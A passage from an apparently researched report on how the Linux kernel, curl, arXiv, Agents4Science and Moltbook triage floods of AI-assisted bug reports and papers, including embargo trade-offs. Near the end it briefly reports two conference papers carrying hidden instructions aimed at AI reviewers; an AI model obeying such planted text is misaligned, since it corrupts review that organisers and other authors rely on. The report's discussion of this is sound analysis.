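A forum can also protect readers' time by keeping its scarcest channel, such as a private security list or a panel of human experts, for contributions that need it. It can send the rest to a place where more people can share the work or where a delay does less harm.

In the queueing model from earlier, a separate channel for urgent contributions can shorten their wait. Nine contributions a week reach a group that can finish ten, and each waits 0.9 weeks on average before anyone starts on it. If one of the nine is urgent and readers always take urgent work next, the urgent one waits 0.1 weeks on average and the other eight wait 1 week. The readers still do as much work as before. A separate channel reduces their load only if other people help with what goes there, or if some of it goes unread.

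Forums have sorted contributions by origin (whether a person or an AI produced them), by importance and by type.

| Forum | Scarce channel | What goes elsewhere | Sorted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Private security list | Ordinary bugs and bugs that people find with AI | Importance and origin |
| curl | Private report tracker | Minor security flaws | Importance |
| arXiv, computer science | Moderators' queue | Review and position papers, until a journal or conference accepts them | Type |
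| Agents4Science, a conference for AI-written papers | Human experts | Papers with low scores from AI reviewers | Estimated quality |

### The kernel's private security list

People who find a serious flaw in Linux can report it to a private list, whose members help confirm it and prepare a fix before attackers learn about it. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer quoted in Willison (2026), says the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, then perhaps ten a week, with AI slop accounting for the increase. In early 2026 it received five to ten a day. Most of these were correct, so the team had to bring in more maintainers. Every day they also saw two people report the same bug, which was new to them.

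A private list handles duplicates badly because reporters can't see what others have sent. Maintainers were spending their time pointing people to fixes from weeks earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. In May, Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" and said that bugs found by AI were "pretty much by definition not secret".

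Tarreau proposed a new rule on 8 May, and Kroah-Hartman approved it. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, requires anyone who used AI to identify a bug to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. The reporter should not publish the reproducer, the program that triggers the bug, but can mention that one exists and let maintainers ask for it privately.

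The kernel team also sorts reports by importance, reserving the private list for urgent bugs that put many users at risk and that an attacker could easily exploit on a correctly configured system. Most reports to the security team had been ordinary bugs that people mistook for security problems. The team prefers to handle such bugs in public because a small closed group may overlook a legitimate use of the code or be unable to test a fix properly.

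### Whether secrecy still protects users

Security teams often put a serious flaw under embargo, meaning everyone who knows about it keeps quiet until a fix is ready. This protects users only if no attacker finds the flaw in the meantime.

Suppose other people find a particular bug about once a week on average, and one finder in 20 is an attacker. The chance that at least one attacker finds it is about 47 percent during a 90-day embargo and about 5 percent during a seven-day embargo. Publishing the report immediately would tell every attacker who follows the list about the bug, so a one-week embargo is safer in this example. Immediate publication becomes more attractive if the embargo would last for months, or if working in private delays the fix.

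Some evidence suggests that other people do find the same bugs quickly. Kroah-Hartman (2026) reported that different groups were sending the kernel team the same bug within the few days it took to merge a fix. But a subtle flaw that only one researcher found after a long search produces no duplicates, and the kernel's rule makes it public too if the researcher used AI.

*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) describes the same dilemma at OpenStack, a cloud-computing platform with a maximum embargo of 90 days. Handling so many reports in private caused accidents that broke embargoes early, and developers were using public AI services to fix flaws that were supposed to be secret. If reports were public from the start, more people could help.

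Stanley's colleagues gave several reasons to keep embargoes. One was that AI services are slow and expensive, so anyone could repeat a discovery only in the sense that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. That is less convincing when a scan can produce thousands of findings for $315, as in Contrast Security's example, though it may still hold for the hardest flaws. Another was that anything developers typed into an AI service would take about six months to reach a new model, and the embargo would have ended by then. Stanley decided to keep embargoes but to remind colleagues to use them only when necessary.

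In the same discussion, someone writing for a company called ROI AI objected that public reports put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers. Bachmeyer (2026) replied that secrecy can itself lengthen the time to a patch, and that an attacker with the same tool could exploit the flaw while maintainers were carefully guarding it. (Bachmeyer ended by suspecting that the other side of the argument was a machine promoting a product.)

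Bachmeyer also suggested treating a duplicate report as a signal to end the embargo on that bug. This would be more precise than the kernel's rule because it relies on evidence about the particular bug. However, the team would still have to receive every first report in private, whether or not a duplicate later arrived.

Coopersmith (2026) listed the developers of three DNS servers, which look up internet addresses, among those who seemed to agree that secrecy was pointless for bugs found with AI. Their workload explains why that view appeals to them. According to slides for DNS-OARC (2026), a group for people who run such servers, fewer than 10 percent of reports to one of the projects, BIND, and about 5 percent of those to another, PowerDNS, were valid vulnerabilities. But BIND's developers still write fixes in a private repository and make them public just before a release, according to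 ISC's *Prepare for more frequent BIND security updates* (2026).

ISC now publishes tests that reproduce a flaw when it announces the flaw, reasoning that people can mostly discover the tests with AI anyway. That reasoning also casts doubt on how much the kernel team gains by withholding reproducers. The team notes in its own documentation that AI tools can often generate them, so an attacker who reads a detailed public report may soon have a working exploit.

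Publishing a fix while hiding its purpose has risks too. At the end of April 2026, Hyunwoo Kim privately told the kernel's maintainers about two flaws, together known as Dirty Frag, and sent patches to a public networking list. On 7 May, Kim gave the details to a private list for distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users. The same day, an unrelated person published an exploit for one of the flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*. Kim then released everything with the distributions' agreement, although their patches were not ready, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* reports. A patch that had been public for a week could have revealed the flaw to anyone who understood the code. A fully public report would have warned both the distributions and attackers a week earlier.

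Embargoes are still common for flaws that affect several distributions. The private list where Kim shared the details handled 139 reports from January through October 2026, according to Openwall, which hosts it. Half of the embargoes lasted less than a week, and the longest lasted 58 days.

Tarreau hopes the flood will pass. In a comment that rgmoore (2026) quoted in *Significant raise of reports*, he suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were introducing new ones, which would gradually clear an old backlog. As rgmoore pointed out, this works only if developers examine new code just as closely before accepting it.

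### Minor curl flaws in public

The curl project sorts security reports by severity, regardless of who found the flaw or how. Since 26 October 2026, it has wanted LOW and MEDIUM reports filed in its public GitHub issue tracker, and only HIGH and CRITICAL ones in its private HackerOne tracker. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) states that the team quickly judged over 90 percent of recent years' reports to be below HIGH. At October's rate of about ten reports a day, that would leave at most one a day in the private tracker.

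Curl's approach differs from the kernel's when someone uses AI to find a serious flaw. Anthropic recently reported a HIGH-severity flaw in curl, presumably found with the help of its own models. The kernel's rule treats any flaw found with AI as public, however dangerous it is, whereas curl's rule would keep this one private.

The change was smaller than it sounds, because curl already fixed minor flaws in public. Stenberg explained in 2025 that the team made these fixes without mentioning security. Attackers had to work out which of many fixes mattered, as they did with Dirty Frag. Now the team publicly labels the security fixes. Releases are normally eight weeks apart, so attackers could know about a flaw for almost two months before most users receive the fix. Stenberg regretted this but saw no way to avoid it, and he limited the policy to flaws that were "not terrible".

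He hoped that more people would share the work of judging reports, writing fixes and drafting the security notices, though he did not expect each report to take less work. Whenever curl announced a set of fixes, people with AI tools immediately searched for omissions in them and for similar mistakes nearby. If the fixes were openly labelled from the start, those people could search before the release.

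Stenberg had also considered ignoring LOW reports altogether. The obstacle was the appeals process in the CVE system, an international catalogue of known vulnerabilities. If curl refused to list a real vulnerability, someone else could list it instead.

*Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a procedure in which a maintainer first tags a report `vuln:ASSESS`, and anyone may comment on it. The maintainers then replace the tag with `vuln:LOW`, `vuln:MEDIUM` or, if the problem is just a bug, `vuln:NONE`. Anyone who disagrees can ask them to reconsider but needs a convincing argument. The discussion and the fix are public immediately, but the full entry goes to the CVE database only on the day of the release.

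### What happened at curl

By 14 November the team had received more than 50 reports in public, according to *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). This count may or may not include the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner, which Stenberg had split into separate GitHub issues over several days. If it does, very few reports came from anyone else.

The five findings that the maintainers confirmed as vulnerabilities were all rated LOW, and most of the rest were ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one suggested a patch that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The confirmed rate of 11 percent was below curl's average for 2026, but 80 percent of the findings were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43 percent for other reports that year. Stenberg concluded that the scanner was good at finding problems but labeled them vulnerabilities far too readily. The team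 had also raised its requirements for a LOW rating, so it might have confirmed more of these findings a few months earlier.

In the week to 21 November, the team received eight new reports and confirmed none. *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) describes it as convenient that the reports were already on GitHub, because the team could easily turn one into an ordinary bug. The new policy probably made this easier, since on HackerOne a maintainer would have had to close the report and get somebody to open a public issue.

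The policy's effect on the number of reports is much less certain. Stenberg noticed that people were sending more bugs found with AI without calling them security problems, so some of the apparent fall in vulnerability reports may come from people describing the same kind of finding differently. One quiet week could also be chance. By early December he was again receiving "quite a large amount" of reports, and they were harder to count because they no longer arrived in one place.

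By 21 November, Curl had also merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record. Five of the 14 people with at least ten merged changes were newcomers. Stenberg thought the additional public issues gave newcomers more places to start, but the policy had been in force for less than a tenth of the year, so it can explain only a small part of the record. In *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026), he said the number of pull requests had been rising for several months and credited AI with giving many new contributors the help and confidence they needed. Curl had also lowered its limit on open pull requests in late October, which makes the effect of public reporting even harder to isolate.

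The newcomers fix bugs, but some of the work has moved from assessing reports to reviewing patches, which now takes more of Stenberg's time. The team could measure the benefit by comparing how long reports took to get a verdict before and after October, and by counting how often an outsider's comment changed the verdict.

Some findings in the public tracker don't get prompt attention. Of the 41 real problems the scanner found, 11 remained unfixed on 18 November. In early December Anthropic sent 25 more findings, all rated LOW, and the team put them off until after its next release. That is a sensible use of a separate channel, because the findings were less urgent than the release. But the public tracker will have its own permanent backlog if new batches keep arriving faster than volunteers can fix the old ones.

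### Mistakes in sorting

A team can publish a private report later but can't make a public one secret again, so both projects favour the private channel in doubtful cases. The kernel team would rather check a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability, and curl lets researchers who are unsure how severe their finding is ask through HackerOne.

A researcher might mistake a HIGH flaw for a LOW one and report it publicly. Stenberg considers this unlikely because researchers almost never understate a problem. They often overstate it, which is safer for users but wastes maintainers' time. If every sender believed their report was HIGH, the private tracker would be as full as before. When a report is overrated, curl closes it, publishes it and asks the sender to resubmit it on GitHub.

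Maintainers can misjudge severity too. Stenberg (2026) writes in *a CVE dispute* that the team does not know how people use curl, so it can't take that into account. A flaw in a rarely used option might be LOW for almost everyone but serious for a company whose product depends on it. The public discussion lets that company object, if someone there follows curl's issue tracker.

The kernel team has a different problem, since only the reporter knows whether AI helped to identify a bug. Someone who wants a private reply can simply not mention the AI, just as many developers left out the `Assisted-by` tag. Honest reporters may also be confused, because they must treat a dangerous flaw found with AI as public, but according to the next paragraph of the documentation, anyone unsure whether a bug belongs on the security list should report it privately. As more researchers use AI, the rule will also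 send more of the serious flaws to public lists, including some that nobody else was about to find.

### Review articles on arXiv

arXiv sorts some computer-science papers by type. Under the rule it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), authors of review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, must first get them through peer review at a journal or conference. The rule is narrower than some people thought. 404 Media had to correct a story that made it appear to cover every computer-science paper still under review.

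Such a restriction could save time for readers as well as moderators. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) likens the flood of surveys to a denial-of-service attack. A good survey compares and criticises research so that others don't have to read everything. If twenty generated surveys with unchecked citations cover the same field, readers have to work out which one to trust before any of them saves time.

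Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested whether AI text was mainly in review papers. They used a language model to separate reviews (including position papers) from other papers, and ran the detector Pangram on a sample of titles and abstracts. In 2025, Pangram flagged 43 percent of computer-science reviews and 23 percent of other papers. But there were about 12,000 reviews, compared with 141,000 other papers. They estimated that AI wrote about 4,800 reviews and 26,800 other papers, or almost six times as many. These totals are somewhat lower than the percentages imply.

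These figures probably overstate how many papers AI wrote. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of papers with flagged abstracts, it flagged only 58 percent of them. This hardly affects the comparison between reviews and other papers, because the percentage was similar for both.

Elazar and Antoniak conclude that the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time. Reviews were about 8 percent of the computer-science papers posted, and arXiv was growing so fast that removing all of them would not have relieved moderators for long. However, the data cover only posted papers. If moderators were also rejecting many poor reviews, the rule saved them more work than the 8 percent suggests. A review may also take longer to judge than its length implies, since it often has no new result that a moderator can quickly recognise as research.

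The rule affects some fields far more than others. Nearly half the papers in the Computers & Society category were reviews or position papers, compared with about 2 percent in computer vision. Authors can still post these papers after acceptance, but they may have to wait months, which matters in a debate about a new technology. The Stanford Digital Repository invites Stanford authors to post such papers there and get a permanent identifier immediately, but researchers who browse arXiv for new work might not look there. Authors elsewhere may have no similar service.

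Sending papers to peer review also sends some of the flood to referees. In 2026 the NeurIPS conference ran Pangram on the 969 submissions to its track for position papers. NeurIPS reported that 273 of them, or 28 percent, got the highest score, meaning that every part of the paper seemed to contain AI-generated text, not that AI wrote every word. Nobody has shown that arXiv's rule brought these papers to the conference. But referees can hardly be a reliable filter for arXiv if they face a similar flood, especially since they are supposed to read each paper much more closely than a moderator does.

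### Discussion before code

Software projects can review ideas separately from finished work. PyTorch, for example, requires an "actionable" issue before a pull request, and Godot requires new contributors to get permission before they propose a feature. Maintainers can then reject an unwanted idea without reading the code for it.

As with Ghostty's vouch requests, maintainers save time because a short proposal is quicker to read than a patch. Contributors also avoid writing patches that nobody will merge, although this matters less when AI writes them.

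The discussion channel can flood too. At tldraw, careless AI-written issues led outsiders' AI tools to produce patches for problems that did not exist, so requiring an issue before a patch helps only if somebody has checked the issue. Waiting for approval also makes little sense for a one-line correction, which a maintainer can read as quickly as a proposal. Godot's exception for bug fixes and documentation avoids that delay.

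### A conference for AI-written papers

In October 2025 researchers from Stanford and the company Together AI held Agents4Science, an online conference where AI systems were the main authors and the first reviewers. Most journals and conferences forbid AI authors, so researchers often hide how much AI did. At Agents4Science they had to disclose how much AI did at each stage of the work.

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 253 complete submissions. Three language models scored each one from 1 to 6. Only the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, fewer than a third of the total, went to a human expert, and the organisers accepted 48. Projects where AI had done at least 95 percent of every stage produced nearly a quarter of the submissions but only 15 percent of the accepted papers.

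The AI reviewers decided which papers the experts would see, but their scores varied widely. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.2. On papers that experts also scored, Gemini's score differed from the expert's by 2.7 points on average, and GPT-5's by 0.9. A paper that Gemini scored 6 needed only a 3 from each of the other two models to reach an expert. Since no expert reviewed the 174 papers below the threshold, nobody knows how many good ones the models rejected. Newer models might do better, but the organisers would need experts to read a random sample of rejected papers to find out.

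A program searched the web for every reference and found no problem in 111 papers. The other 142 each had at least one reference that might not exist. Another program found two papers containing hidden instructions to the AI reviewers.

A conference like this lets people submit AI-written research openly, but it can't make them do so. Someone who wants a publication for a job application will probably prefer an established conference and may not disclose the AI's role. Agents4Science attracted more than 1,800 registrations, so its papers had a potential audience, but it is uncertain whether later conferences of this kind would attract as much interest.

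### Forums for agents alone

Moltbook, a social network that opened in early 2026, goes further by having AI agents write both the posts and the replies. In principle, agents could argue there at any length without taking up human readers' time.

Agents on Moltbook answered quickly but rarely held a conversation. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that about 95 percent of posts received a comment, and the first typically arrived within 24 seconds. Only 6.5 percent of comments received a reply. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 519,297 threads with at least one comment and found that in 86 percent of them, nobody replied to any comment. In 91 percent, the agent that wrote the post never commented in the thread. Comments directly under a post shared only about 3 percent of their vocabulary with the post, which suggests that many had little to do with it.

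These studies describe a general social network whose agents had no decision to reach, so agents with a shared task might do better. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), which covers Moltbook's first week, proposes testing memory aids, thread summaries and prompts to return to a discussion. Its comparison with the human site Reddit is limited because only about 2 percent of Moltbook threads had a close enough match.

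A standards group could keep agents' comments off its mailing list by sending its members' agents to a separate forum like Moltbook. But rough consensus requires someone to answer each objection, and people who posted on Moltbook seldom returned to reply. Members who wanted to use the agents' work would have to search thousands of unanswered comments for the objections that mattered.
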